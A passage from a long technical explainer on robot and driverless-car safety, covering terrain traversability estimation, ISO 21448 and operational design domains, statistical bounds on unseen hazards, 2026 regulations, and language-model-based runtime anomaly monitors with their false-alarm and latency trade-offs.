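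Half of these losses happened on rails. Neither team explains whether the map showed the rails correctly. Even a perfect elevation map would show a rail only as a low ridge, which a legged robot can normally step over, and wouldn't show how slippery the steel was. Whether a foot could jam beside the rail depends on details a few centimetres across, smaller than the 10 cm cells in CSIRO's map.

To remedy this, CSIRO relied on its supervisor, who gave the area around the tracks a low priority in the final. Bluey went on to explore a subway platform and walk down the stairs beyond it. This worked because the team had already lost two robots there, but rescuers at a real disaster don't get practice runs on the same course.

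DARPA's machinery had closed a passage behind Rat, so when Rat broke down, it blocked the only remaining route to a large cavern where the supervisor wanted to launch a drone. CSIRO's last working ground robot had to go back through the cave. Fallen robots kept transmitting, so it could collect Bluey's data by radio once it got close enough, and the team scored its final point with 25 seconds left.

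Before the final, CSIRO's tracked robots had repeatedly burned out their motors. The first time, during the 2020 competition in the power plant, a track caught on a hook set in concrete. Later, tracks lost their grip and kept spinning while the software tried to free the robot. The team fitted stronger motors and had the system monitor one more variable, the temperature inside each motor, which it estimated from the current and a sensor on the casing. The robot could then use high power in short bursts without burning out its motors.

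Measuring the robot's own state, unlike mapping the terrain, lets the software respond to a problem without identifying its cause. If STEP commands a wheeled robot to move and it stays where it is, the software treats it as stuck and wiggles the wheels, whether the cause is a cable, mud or something unforeseen. If the robot tilts too far, the software backs it up along the way it came. Dixit and colleagues tested the second response by forcing a robot into a dangerous tilt on a pile of rubble, and it recovered. These reactions can't protect a robot from a cliff, because by the time it detects a problem, it is too late to recover.

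The supervisors could also overlook things. CERBERUS set its gas alarm at half the official concentration, hoping to detect leaks from further away. One robot then sent 30 gas reports in five minutes. The supervisor had to review them while directing the other robots, and scored no points between minutes 15 and 33. CSIRO's robots sent 203 object reports during the hour, 174 of them false. The low gas threshold might have been worthwhile if software, rather than one person, had checked the reports.

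### Learning which ground is passable

A map based only on shape can show tall grass as an obstacle and flat mud as safe ground. Recent methods therefore estimate traversability from camera images, often with vision-language models, which connect pictures with words.

*TRACE* (2026) uses CLIPSeg, a model that marks the parts of an image matching a text prompt. It runs in real time and needs no training on the specific terrain. In one example, a lidar-based method couldn't find the edges of a path through dense grass, while *TRACE* found a continuous route. However, its output overlapped best with existing terrain labels for the easiest class of ground, followed by granular surfaces, so it was less accurate on ground where mistakes are more likely to damage a robot.

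Some hazards aren't visible in the image. In *Towards Zero-Shot Terrain Traversability Estimation*, Germann, Mints and Neubert (2025) give the example of a puddle in a forest. A robot that has learned to cross puddles may drive into one that is too muddy, while a robot that has learned to avoid water may push through dense vegetation to get around a shallow puddle. They call the problem "inherently ill-posed". As with Waymo's floods, a better model of the same image won't reveal how deep the water is, though a legged robot could test the depth with one foot.

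Other methods adjust their estimates to a particular robot and place. In *From Language Priors to Field Adaptation* (2026), the system starts with terrain preferences derived from language. It stores them as reference points among the features that a vision-language model extracts from images. Later training moves these points to suit the place where the robot works, but leaves the model unchanged. This should need much less data than training from scratch, but if the model represents firm and soft sand the same way, moving the reference points can't separate them.

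Learning from experience is also biased, because a robot gets far more data about ground it has crossed than about ground that would destroy it. *Visual Prompt Based Reasoning for Offroad Mapping using Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that gaps in the training data can limit how well a model copes with new terrain, and suggests that large multimodal models may adapt better.

Before the final, CSIRO had to decide how to get its 780 mm wide tracked robots through 800 mm doors, which is very hard to plan on a grid of 10 cm cells. A learned method succeeded 93% of the time in simulation and 73% of the time on a real robot, but the team chose a hand-written planner because it expected the learned one to do badly in places unlike its training data. The course had far narrower tunnels than the team had anticipated, and the tracked robots used the hand-written planner for 21% of the time they spent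 following paths. The choice looks sensible, although nobody tried the learned method on that course.

In *PIVOT* (Jiao, Zhao and Sahak, 2026), a vision-language model predicts how much energy a robot will use on a patch of ground, how much it will vibrate and how much its wheels will slip. Jiao and colleagues check how well each prediction correlates with physical measurements on real ground, and give the more reliable predictions more weight in the final score. This is better than trusting the model's description of the terrain, but the correlations come from ground that the robot was able to drive over, and may not hold for a bog.

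To save time, *PIVOT* normally plans from shape alone and consults the model only when it can't find a path. A robot with no path can stop and wait, so even a slow model would do little harm. This can get a robot through tall grass that looks like a wall, but it doesn't help with flat mud, because the shape-based planner finds a path across the mud and never consults the model. To catch that mistake, the robot would have to check ground that already looks safe, which is most of the ground it crosses.

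## Declaring a scope and searching beyond it: ISO 21448 and the operational design domain

No part of the Uber SUV broke before it killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Its sensors detected her, its computer kept running and its brakes worked. Engineers using the car industry's older safety methods, which are designed to find faults, would have found little to fix. Standards have since been written for systems that are dangerous even when they work as designed.

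### Dangerous without being broken

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for electrical and electronic systems. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) explains that its analysis covers only hazards caused by failures in those systems. For example, if a failed memory chip could stop a car from responding to the brake pedal, engineers rate how bad the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and whether the driver could still avoid an accident. The worse the rating, the more rigorously they must design and test the part.

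ISO 21448, published in 2022 after a provisional version in 2019, covers "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It deals with risks that arise because the design is inadequate for the situation, such as when a working camera can't pick out a red light against a low sun.

Whether a problem falls under ISO 26262 or SOTIF depends on what the designers specified. If Uber's specification had required the program to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, discarding them would have been a software fault, covered by ISO 26262. If the specification had required the program to discard them, doing so would have been a SOTIF problem. For driverless cars, inadequate design is probably a bigger danger than broken parts. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, consider hardware errors less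 important than other sources of error, such as a badly trained perception network.

### Four areas and a loop

Engineers using ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether they make the car behave dangerously.

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a car parked at the kerb | Area 2: steam from a manhole, which the lidar mistakes for a wall |
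| Unknown | Area 4: a pedestrian in a costume nobody has tested, whom the car still avoids | Area 3: a polished tanker that reflects an empty road |

Strictly speaking, the tanker scenario was no longer in area 3 once someone had written it down, because area 3 contains only unknown scenarios. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) identifies the explicit treatment of unknown, unsafe scenarios as the original feature of the standard. The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3.

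*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) sets out the process, which can be illustrated with the steam example. Engineers identify the hazard, here needless hard braking with another car close behind. They rate it and decide how much risk is acceptable, say one collision per 100 million km. Then they look for its triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose the weakness in the design, and estimate how often these occur. Suppose the car meets a cloud of steam every 10,000 km and brakes hard for one cloud in 50, and another car runs into it in one of every 20 such stops. That makes one collision per 10 million km, ten times the acceptable rate.

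The engineers therefore change the design, perhaps by having the camera confirm what the lidar detects, so that the car brakes for only one cloud in 1,000. The estimate falls to one collision per 200 million km, and the car can go on to testing. Engineers test the known scenarios, search for unknown ones, and judge the remaining risk before release. If the risk is too high at any step, they change the design again. After release, they watch for new problems, which according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) include signs that their risk estimate was wrong.

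The loop is necessary because a remedy can create a new hazard. If engineers make a car wait for its camera to confirm an obstacle, it may drive into a white lorry that the camera can't distinguish from the sky. They have then removed a known hazardous scenario (area 2) but added an unknown one (area 3).

Finding triggering conditions takes imagination, but some methods make the search more systematic. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) applies one, system-theoretic process analysis, to an autonomous vehicle. Engineers take each command in the system, such as "brake", and ask how it could do harm if it were given too late, too early, for too long or not at all. They then work backwards to possible causes. This has an advantage over listing objects, because "no braking with something in the lane" covers a mattress even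 if nobody has thought of mattresses, but someone still has to think of why the car might not brake.

Nobody knows how large area 3 is. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of the research, found that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) also points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. For example, a thousand unknown scenarios that each kill someone once in a trillion kilometres together cause one death per billion kilometres, a tenth of the rate from a single known scenario that kills someone once in 100 million kilometres.

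According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), readers of the standard can interpret "hazardous event" in two ways. Two teams could therefore follow the same process, count different events, and report different figures for the same car.

### Arguing that a car is safe

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, a written argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The developer states a claim, gives the reasons for believing it, and attaches the evidence. The standard sets no pass mark, but it contains long lists of topics that the developer must address or justify leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment.

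Suppose a company claims that its cars won't enter closed lanes. It might argue that crews mark closures with cones, and that its cars detect cones and never drive between them. Tests can support the claims about the cars, but the claim about road crews is an assumption that a single closure marked with flares would refute. If the company writes the argument out, a road worker or an assessor can spot this weakness before a car does any damage. The company also learns what to look for afterwards, since every report of a closure marked with flares counts against its claim.

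The drawback is that the developer writes the argument and wants it to succeed. A reviewer has to notice a hazard the argument leaves out, which is much harder than finding an error in what it includes. The lists help with hazards that somebody has met before. For new hazards, reviewers who know the site probably help, as a miner at Pike River would have known about the water.

### Writing an ODD entry for rain

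A company can shorten the search by limiting where its cars drive. If the operational design domain (ODD) excludes snow, nobody has to test the car in snow, as long as the car stays out of it. Under the UN's new rules on automated driving, manufacturers must describe the ODD's geographic limits, roads, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the other road users the vehicle may meet, according to the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

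Each entry has to become something a car can check and act on. The table shows a possible entry for heavy rain. The figures are invented, except 7.6 mm per hour, which is a common threshold for heavy rain.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Rain up to 7.6 mm per hour, on roads with limits up to 45 mph |
| Sensor check | The windscreen's rain sensor, the loss of lidar range, and weather-radar data every five minutes |
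| At an estimated 4 mm per hour | Accept no new passengers and drive at 40 mph or less |
| At an estimated 6 mm per hour | Leave the road at the nearest safe place and stop |
| Return to service | Less than 4 mm per hour for ten minutes |

The car stops at 6 rather than 7.6 because its estimate could be too low. If the sensors can read up to 20% too low, the true rate at a reading of 6 could be as high as 6/0.8 = 7.5. The ten-minute wait keeps the car from going in and out of service with every passing shower.

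The 40 mph limit comes from the stopping distance, v²/(2a) + vL, where v is the speed, a is the braking deceleration and L is the delay before braking. Suppose the car reliably detects a pedestrian only within 50 m in rain near the limit, the wet road allows braking at 4 m/s², and the delay is half a second. The car needs about 61 m to stop from 45 mph (20.1 m/s), so it would hit someone it detected at 50 m. It needs only 49 m from 40 mph (17.9 m/s). A rain limit therefore makes little sense without a speed limit. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, records a proposal to state in the UN guidance that the values of ODD attributes depend on one another.

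Even with a careful entry, a car can leave its ODD without detecting it. Heavy rain can impair the same lidar that is supposed to measure it. The radar data may be five minutes old, and at 40 mph the car covers more than 3 miles in that time. Rain is also only a proxy for the danger. An hour after the storm, the rain reading is zero and every check passes, but the underpass may still be flooded. Waymo's weather-related restrictions could have had a similar gap.

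A car can't check for a condition that nobody listed. Suppose a lorry spills cooking oil across the road. Even if a cautious company wrote its ODD as a list of permitted conditions, which excludes the oil by default, the car has no test for oil and drives on as if oil were permitted. A runtime monitor, which checks for signs that the system's assumptions may no longer hold, might catch some of these cases.

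Dangers outside the ODD can therefore be unknown. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* gives inputs from outside the ODD as an example of "unsafe-known" situations, and inputs from outside the training distribution as an example of "unsafe-unknown" ones. The "unsafe-known" label fits snow, which somebody excluded by name, but not the oil, which is also outside the ODD but unknown.

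Driver-assistance systems have the same blind spots. According to the EU rules published on EUR-Lex, such a system may fail to recognise certain environmental conditions, and the driver must always remain in control. An automated driving system (ADS), by contrast, has to manage every situation reasonably expected within its ODD without a driver's help.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statistics can give a rough idea of how much danger is left. The limit of three per million kilometres, worked out earlier for a fleet that had never met a particular hazard, is an example of the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n miles, the 95% upper bound on its rate per mile is

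p ≈ 3/n

The same calculation applies to hours of driving. Popov and colleagues give 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour as the level that would match an average human driver in Germany. To show with 95% confidence that a car does at least as well, a company would need 300,000 hours without an accident. A hundred cars driving eight hours a day would take just over a year. If one accident happened, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n, and the company would need about 474,000 hours in total.

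Deaths are much rarer. At a typical American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the rule requires 275 million miles without a death. Popov and colleagues consider proof by driving alone impractical before mass deployment because it would take too much testing, so some of the confidence has to come from other evidence.

The rule assumes that every mile carries the same independent chance of the event, that future miles will be like past ones, and that somebody would have recorded the event if it had happened. A fleet of driverless cars may violate each of these assumptions. Identical software makes mistakes come in clusters, so a million miles may provide less evidence than a million independent miles would. Future miles also differ from past ones when the fleet enters a city with new roads or a software update changes the car. Waymo's trouble with school buses began with an update, so a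 strict engineer would restart the count after every release.

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next encounter will be of a type nobody has logged before. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on wartime codebreaking, estimated it by the share of observations whose type has appeared exactly once. Suppose a company has logged 10,000 encounters, and 200 of them are of a type that appears only once. Then

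P(new type) ≈ 200/10,000 = 2%

This is because an encounter removed at random would be of a type missing from the other 9,999 only if it was one of the 200. The next encounter is about as likely to be of a new type as the one removed.

This works if encounters are independent draws from a world that isn't changing. If 15 cars log the same flood, floods will look familiar and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort encounters. If they split "animal on the road" into species, more types will have a single entry, and the estimate will go up even though the road is the same. A car can log only what it detects, so the estimate omits any hazard that leaves no trace in the data.

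Most new types may be harmless. If four of the 200 single entries were hazardous, the chance that the next encounter is of a new, hazardous type is about 4/10,000, or 0.04%. Four cases are very few to base an estimate on, but this figure is closer to what a company needs to know about area 3.

### The heavy tail

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that a company may not be able to make its cars safe by test-driving them until they have met nearly every kind of dangerous surprise. Two imaginary cities, Springfield and Shelbyville, each have one such surprise every 10,000 miles on average. Springfield has ten types, each occurring once per 100,000 miles, while Shelbyville has 100,000 types, each occurring once per billion miles.

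A company drives a million miles in each city, meets about 100 surprises in each, and fixes every type it has met. In Springfield, it has almost certainly met all ten types and so removed the danger. In Shelbyville, nearly all of the 100 surprises were of different types, so the company has fixed about 100 types out of 100,000, and surprises will now come every 10,010 miles instead of every 10,000. Shelbyville's surprises have a heavy tail, meaning very rare types together make up a large part of the total.

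Both test records would contain about 100 surprises, but their Good–Turing estimates would differ, because hardly any type would appear only once in Springfield's log and nearly every type would in Shelbyville's. A developer's own log therefore contains some evidence about whether the tail is heavy.

Developers reply that they learn from privately owned cars, not just a few test cars. Ten million such cars, each driven 10,000 miles a year, cover 100 billion miles and would meet every one of Shelbyville's types about 100 times a year. Engineers can also take one recorded mattress and vary its size, position and lighting in simulation. The best part of the reply may be that one remedy can cover many types. A car that avoids anything solid in its lane will avoid mattresses, ladders and thousands of other objects.

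This is a good answer for hazards that a car can record and a simulator can reproduce. However, the ten million cars would produce ten million surprises a year, and someone has to pick them out of the ordinary driving and decide what to do about them. A simulator can vary a hazard only in the ways its programmers included. If every puddle in the simulator has a depth that the car can read off, no number of runs will reveal that the car can't judge the depth of a real one.

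### Where missed hazards do most harm

A company that can't remove every blind spot has to decide which to work on first. Popov and colleagues built a model to help with that decision. It divides driving into eight situations, according to whether the car is in an intersection or between intersections, whether it is traveling above or below 15 m/s (54 km/h), and whether there is a hazard that requires braking. They used recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads to estimate how often cars move between these situations. In one set of experiments, they assumed that the car initially misses one hazard in 1,000 and notices it after a short delay, when it may be too late to respond.

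After 9,100 hours, or just over a year of non-stop driving, the chance of a serious accident was about 0.1%. The chance was roughly a tenth of that if the car overlooked only one hazard in 10,000. When Popov and colleagues allowed misses in only one situation at a time, misses during fast driving between intersections caused the most serious accidents, followed by those during fast driving in intersections. At low speeds, misses in intersections did more harm than misses elsewhere.

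This is probably because fast-moving cars mostly have to brake between intersections. In the recordings, fast-moving cars started braking 2,870 times between intersections and twice inside them, although others were already braking when they entered. The ranking is based on the total harm from misses, so it doesn't show where a single miss is most dangerous.

It also applies only to collisions between cars. The model treats every accident below 15 m/s (54 km/h) as minor, which is reasonable for people inside a car but not for a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h. Intersections might rank much higher if pedestrians were included.

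Popov and colleagues also modelled a car that notices every hazard in time but sometimes responds badly, as Waymo's cars did with floodwater. With the higher of two assumed failure rates, the chance of an accident over 9,100 hours exceeded 3%. The researchers chose the failure rates for both bad responses and misses, and they call their rates for misses "likely very optimistic", so the result doesn't show that bad responses matter more than misses.

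Hazards outside a car's scope can limit how low its miss rate goes. If one hazard in 10,000 is of a type the car always misses, it will miss at least one in 10,000, however well it detects the rest.

### The rules in late 2026

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June. There are two versions because countries approve vehicles in different ways. One is a global technical regulation, which each country can adopt into its own law. The other is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and was not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the countries concerned on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

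Both versions rely more on a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring after release than on tests with a pass mark, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Under the draft's general duties, according to Sidley's account, the system must detect and respond to relevant objects and events and must drive without causing a collision. If the system needs a person to take over and that person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security company AUTOCRYPT. Separate guidance covers operation outside the ODD. A compromise on its wording replaced "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

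The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and developers of driverless cars, supported the global regulation but complained that it gives no guidance on how many "reasonably foreseeable" scenarios a manufacturer must address. The Alliance has an interest in lighter duties, but the complaint is fair, since ISO 21448 has no method for counting scenarios either. The Alliance also argued that manufacturers already have a strong incentive to define the ODD precisely, because a loose definition means more testing. But manufacturers also have a commercial incentive to make the ODD wide.

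The Alliance also asked regulators not to require full recertification for small changes to an ODD. This request is reasonable when a company narrows its ODD, since Waymo had to do so within hours of a car entering floodwater. A company that wants to add heavier rain or faster roads can wait for a review.

As of March 2026, according to Sidley, the United States had no federal regulation of this kind and would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. Federal vehicle standards have to be specific and objective, and much of the UN text isn't. NHTSA, the federal regulator, proposed a voluntary programme of evaluation and oversight in 2024 (Sidley, *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*, 2024). On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a year-long comment period on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on work zones and remote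 assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Federal regulators can still order recalls, but mostly after a car has failed to cope with something.

California has gone further since 2018 by requiring any company that wants to deploy driverless cars there to disclose the cars' ODD, certify that they can't drive themselves outside it, and describe how they react if they end up outside it anyway. The state revised its regulations in April 2026. A company can truthfully certify that its cars stay within a mapped area or below a certain speed, but not that they stay off spilled oil, which they have no means of detecting.

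Since July 2026, a state law known as AB 1777 has also let emergency officials send a company a message marking off an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. This can work for hazards that nobody listed, because the official only has to say where the danger is. But someone has to notice the danger first. If that happens only after four cars have driven into a closed lane, the message might still keep out the fifth.

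## Noticing the unfamiliar while driving: fast monitors and slower reasoning

A car has no specific test for a hazard that nobody anticipated, such as spilled cooking oil. A runtime monitor is a more general test that compares the current scene with scenes the car has handled well before and raises an alarm if they differ too much. It can flag hazards that nobody named in advance, but its designers must still decide what it compares and how large a difference should trigger the alarm.

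### Scoring unfamiliarity

Many monitors begin by turning each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers from a neural network that gives similar scenes similar lists. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, describe a simple distance-based score:

s(e) = −max over i of (e · eᵢ) / (‖e‖ ‖eᵢ‖)

Here e is the embedding of the current observation, and the eᵢ are stored embeddings of ordinary observations. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The score is the negative of the similarity to the closest stored observation, so a higher score means a less familiar scene. If that similarity is 0.8, the score is −0.8.

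A confidence-based score uses the car's own classifier instead. The classifier gives each category k a raw score f_k and converts the raw scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_j)

unfamiliarity = 1 − max p_k

If the raw scores for car, cyclist and pedestrian are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the unfamiliarity is 0.33. Raw scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same result, although the network responded much more strongly. An alternative, the energy score −log Σ exp(f_k), distinguishes the two cases. It is −2.4 in the first and −12.4 in the second, and a lower energy means a more familiar input.

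Either kind of score needs a threshold. Sinha and colleagues set theirs at the 95th percentile of the scores for stored ordinary observations. They compare each stored observation only with the others, since it would always match itself perfectly. About 5% of ordinary observations will then raise a false alarm, as long as future driving resembles the stored driving. A higher threshold lowers the false-alarm rate (the share of ordinary observations flagged) but raises the miss rate (the share of anomalies not flagged). Measuring the miss rate also requires a collection of anomalies, which are rare by definition.

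### 360 false alarms an hour

A monitor that checks 10 frames a second checks 36,000 an hour. A false-alarm rate of 1% per frame therefore produces 360 false alarms an hour, and 5% produces 1,800. If a real anomaly turns up once in 100 hours, a monitor with the 1% rate raises 36,000 false alarms for each real anomaly. A car that braked for all of them would risk being hit from behind, the same danger that led Uber to suppress its braking.

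One remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row, but this prevents few interruptions when errors persist across frames, as they do while an odd-looking building stays in view. Suppose that after one false alarm, the next frame has a 90% chance of raising another. The 360 alarms then form about 36 runs, averaging 10 frames each, and 81% of the runs last at least three frames. Requiring three alarms in a row would therefore prevent only about seven of the 36 interruptions. If errors in successive frames were independent, three false alarms in a row would have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million, and the car would be interrupted about once every 28 hours.

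Filtering also delays alarms for real hazards. If the monitor flags each frame of a real hazard with a probability of 80%, independently, it takes 1.25 frames on average to raise one alarm and about 4.8 frames to raise three in a row. At 10 frames per second, the difference is about 0.35 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 m/s travels 10.5 m.

In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) measured how often a vision-language model missed hazards and raised false alarms when labelling five-second windows of driving video as normal or anomalous. Each check took about half a second on a powerful graphics card, down from about 25 seconds before they optimised the model. The model caught 51 of 66 hazards (77%) but also flagged 84 of 180 normal windows (47%). The researchers recommend acting only after several detections in a row. At two checks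 a second, waiting for three detections instead of one adds a second, during which a car moving at 30 m/s travels 30 m. Even if the errors were independent, about one in ten sets of three normal windows would raise an alarm. Runwal and colleagues conclude that this monitor must not be the only safety layer.

They also tested the model with its weights compressed to four bits. On still images of damaged roads, this worked slightly better than milder compression. On video, the share of hazards it caught fell to 10.6%, but its overall accuracy rose from 60% to 69% because it labelled nearly everything normal and most windows were normal. Engineers who checked only accuracy, or only still images, could have approved this version of the monitor.

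### Familiar objects in an odd combination

An unfamiliar sight can be harmless, like the pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, and familiar objects can be misleading. If a lorry is carrying traffic lights to a building site, the car should not obey them. Researchers call this a semantic anomaly, a combination of familiar things that changes what they mean for the driver.

The lorry and a stop sign pictured on a billboard are both real cases. According to *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025), the lorry led a Tesla to detect active signals, and the billboard caused unintended braking. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) recreated both in a driving simulator and tested whether a language model could explain what was odd. The model identified the traffic light on the lorry as cargo and treated an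 ordinary traffic light as normal.

A confidence score is of little use when a lorry is carrying a traffic light, because a detector that is 99% sure it has found a traffic light is correct. Comparing small patches of the image with stored scenes has a similar weakness if those scenes already contain lorries and traffic lights. Comparing descriptions is more promising, since "traffic light on a lorry" and "traffic light above a junction" differ in meaning even if the light looks the same in both.

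### A fast alarm and a slower judgement

Sinha and colleagues built their monitor on such descriptions. An object detector lists what the camera shows, a language model turns the list into an embedding, and the monitor scores how much it differs from stored embeddings of ordinary scenes. If the score is above a threshold, a larger language model receives the description, generates a written assessment of the risk, and selects either continuing or one of several fallbacks. For a delivery drone, these might be landing in a field or in a car park.

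The drone keeps moving while the larger model runs, so by the time an answer arrives, the drone may have passed the point where it could still reach the field. The planner therefore calculates a normal path and a path to each fallback. After an alarm, the drone follows commands that keep all of these fallbacks within reach until the answer is due. If the answer takes at most K steps, the commands u for any two fallback paths i and j must be identical for that long:

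uⁱ(t), …, uⁱ(t + K) = uʲ(t), …, uʲ(t + K)

The same idea applies to a car. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s and can either drive on or stop before reaching a strange object. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 33 m. If the model takes 3.1 seconds to answer, the car covers another 62 m at full speed. It can therefore keep its speed while it waits only if the object is at least 95 m away. If the object is 60 m away, the car has to start slowing down before the model has determined whether there is any danger.

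Sinha and colleagues prove that at least one fallback always remains available and that the robot reaches the chosen one within a fixed time. The proof assumes that a fallback was available at the start, that the planner's model of the robot's motion is accurate, and that the answer arrives within K steps. It doesn't show that the answer is right or that the fast comparison raises an alarm.

With a planner that allowed for the language model's delay in answering, the drone reached the fallback the model had chosen in all 500 simulated flights. The planner from *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), which does not allow for the delay, succeeded in 23% of them, and a planner that only started looking for a fallback after the alarm succeeded in 15%. This is strong evidence for planning around the delay, although the simulation assumed that an answer takes at most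 1.5 seconds. In tests with a real drone, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds, while the object detector and the smallest embedding model together took about 0.05 seconds.

The faster language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, made more errors than GPT-4. In a test with written descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, GPT-4 intervened in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones, while GPT-3.5 Turbo intervened in 82% and 28%. Both models are now old, but GPT-6 Astra's delays in the car-park test suggest that newer models can still need such a planner.

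The fast comparison also involved a trade-off between speed and accuracy. In simulated driving, the best embedding model, Mistral, caught 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms, but took 0.32 seconds per scene. The smaller model, MPNet, took 0.028 seconds and caught 69%. If a car ran Mistral three times a second and errors were independent, it would have a false alarm after 6.7 seconds on average, then wait 3.1 seconds for GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond. It would therefore spend about a third of its time waiting. Waiting is much better than braking hard at every alarm, but the car would often have to slow down to keep its fallbacks available.

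### What later tests found

The 95% figure also depended on perfect object detection. Sinha and colleagues gave the embedding models correct lists of the objects in each scene, partly because their detector sometimes described ordinary stop signs in the simulator as "images of stop signs". Ronecker and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2024 study, later tested methods on the same simulated anomalies using only camera images. One method compared small patches of each image with stored examples, another compared whole objects, and they also tested GPT-4o.

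| Study | Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Better of two monitors built on the car's own object detector | 40% | 6% |
| Sinha and colleagues | Mistral, with correct object lists | 95% | 5% |
| Sinha and colleagues | Image embeddings, with stored drives on the same routes | 86% | 5% |
| Sinha and colleagues | Image embeddings, with stored drives on other routes | 99% | 57% |
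| Ronecker and colleagues | Image patches | 36% | 36% |
| Ronecker and colleagues | Whole objects | 44% | 17% |
| Ronecker and colleagues | GPT-4o | 33% | 3% |

The two rows for image embeddings in the 2024 study show how much a threshold depends on which drives are stored. The threshold was supposed to allow about 5% false alarms, but the rate rose to 57% when the stored drives came from other routes, because the monitor reacted to unfamiliar scenery. The 2025 patch comparison had the same weakness. In one scene, it flagged a Tesla Cybertruck carrying traffic lights because the stored images contained no Cybertrucks, but it didn't flag the lights.

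Stop signs on billboards were the hardest case. Comparing whole objects detected 17% of them, GPT-4o detected 12%, and comparing patches detected 4%. The simulated images may have made the task harder for models trained on real images, and newer models would probably do better. Still, the 2025 results suggest that the fast comparison worked so well in 2024 largely because the researchers had already solved the problem of describing the scene.

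Descriptions can also leave out what matters. When *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) applied the method to a robotic crane, the language model's embeddings barely distinguished between different raw sensor readings, so the researchers translated each joint's speed into one of five phrases, from "very slow" to "very fast". The monitor therefore can't detect a dangerous change in speed that doesn't change the phrase.

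More progress has come from doing the slow reasoning before the alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduced FORTRESS. While a drone flies normally, large models look for places to land and list possible dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". Each query takes about 4 to 16 seconds. After an alarm, the drone only has to check whether places on its route resemble any listed danger (0.011 seconds) and plan a path around those that do (1.28 seconds).

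In simulation, FORTRESS found safe landing paths more often than a version of the 2024 planner, which didn't avoid hazards such as fires on the way to its fallback. But FORTRESS needs a separate monitor to raise the alarm, and its checks depend on the list of dangers and the embedding model. On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best of three embedding models recognised 82% of unsafe descriptions and 98% of safe ones, while another recognised only 51% of unsafe descriptions and 82% of safe ones. Broad categories help, since "near human" covers a person on a ladder even if nobody listed ladders, but a danger that fits none of the categories may still pass as safe.

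A different approach is to check whether the car's action suits the scene, however strange the scene is. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a short video clip, ending before the outcome, to predict whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait, and then compares that prediction with what the car did. For example, a car passes the check if it drives past a stop sign on a billboard and fails if it brakes for the sign.

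On 235 computer-generated clips, this monitor caught 77% of inappropriate actions, compared with 54% for the same model when it judged the whole video in one step. Its false alarm rate was also higher, at 12% compared with 7%. In a variant of the test, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a hazard, which are usually more dangerous. It also treats "continue" and "slow down" as interchangeable, so it would not flag a car that kept its speed when it should have slowed.

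The variant took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 1.4 km. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that time spent on diagnosis may cause the collision the monitor is meant to prevent. But a monitor this slow could still help a fleet. If it had flagged the first Waymo to enter a closed freeway lane, the company might have been able to redirect cars a few minutes behind.

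### Continuous Risk Assessment

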